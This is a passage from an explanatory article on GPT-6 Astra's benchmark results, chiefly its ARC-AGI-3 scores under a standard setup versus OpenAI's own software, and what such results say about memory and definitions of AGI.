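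Astra's scores were also uneven. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) gives Astra's score as 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedures. Percentages on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but the average of such results will look more impressive than the lowest.

### One model, two scores

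OpenAI also announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling them the rules or the goal. The system has to explore, work out how the game behaves and win, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup uses OpenAI's own software, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. These are the results at each level of reasoning effort:

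| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different rows, so the fairest comparison is at maximum reasoning effort, where OpenAI's software adds about 36 points over the standard setup. The setup matters more than reasoning effort, since Astra did far better with OpenAI's software and no extra reasoning than with the standard setup and maximum reasoning. The best run with OpenAI's software also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

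OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The standard setup had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again.

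OpenAI's setup seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people playing these games remember their earlier reasoning, and nobody would test human intelligence by erasing it after each move. The standard setup is better for comparing models with one another, because otherwise the result depends partly on each company's software. ARC Prize now reports both. It also thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, which is reasonable if AGI is supposed to cope with unhelpful conditions, though people don't have to meet that requirement.

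With OpenAI's setup and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested roughly 500 members of the public and expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. That prediction failed within months of the benchmark's launch in March. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, again only with OpenAI's setup.

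ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which is consistent with its statement when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects many failures on open-ended real-world work.

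The two scores are also direct evidence about memory. Keeping the model's train of thought removed most of its difficulty within a game, so software could fill that gap. This doesn't show that software can also fill the larger gap, which is that the model can't store what it has learned and build on it for months. A system that played a thousand games and was better at the next one because of them would have gone some way towards filling the larger gap, but this test doesn't measure that kind of improvement.

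The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a region whose borders blur as one approaches. When machines could do little except play chess and label photographs, they were far from meeting any definition of AGI, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Now the date of AGI's arrival depends on which definition is used. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI had arrived by 2023, Brockman thinks it may have arrived with Astra, and by Bach's standard it has not arrived yet.
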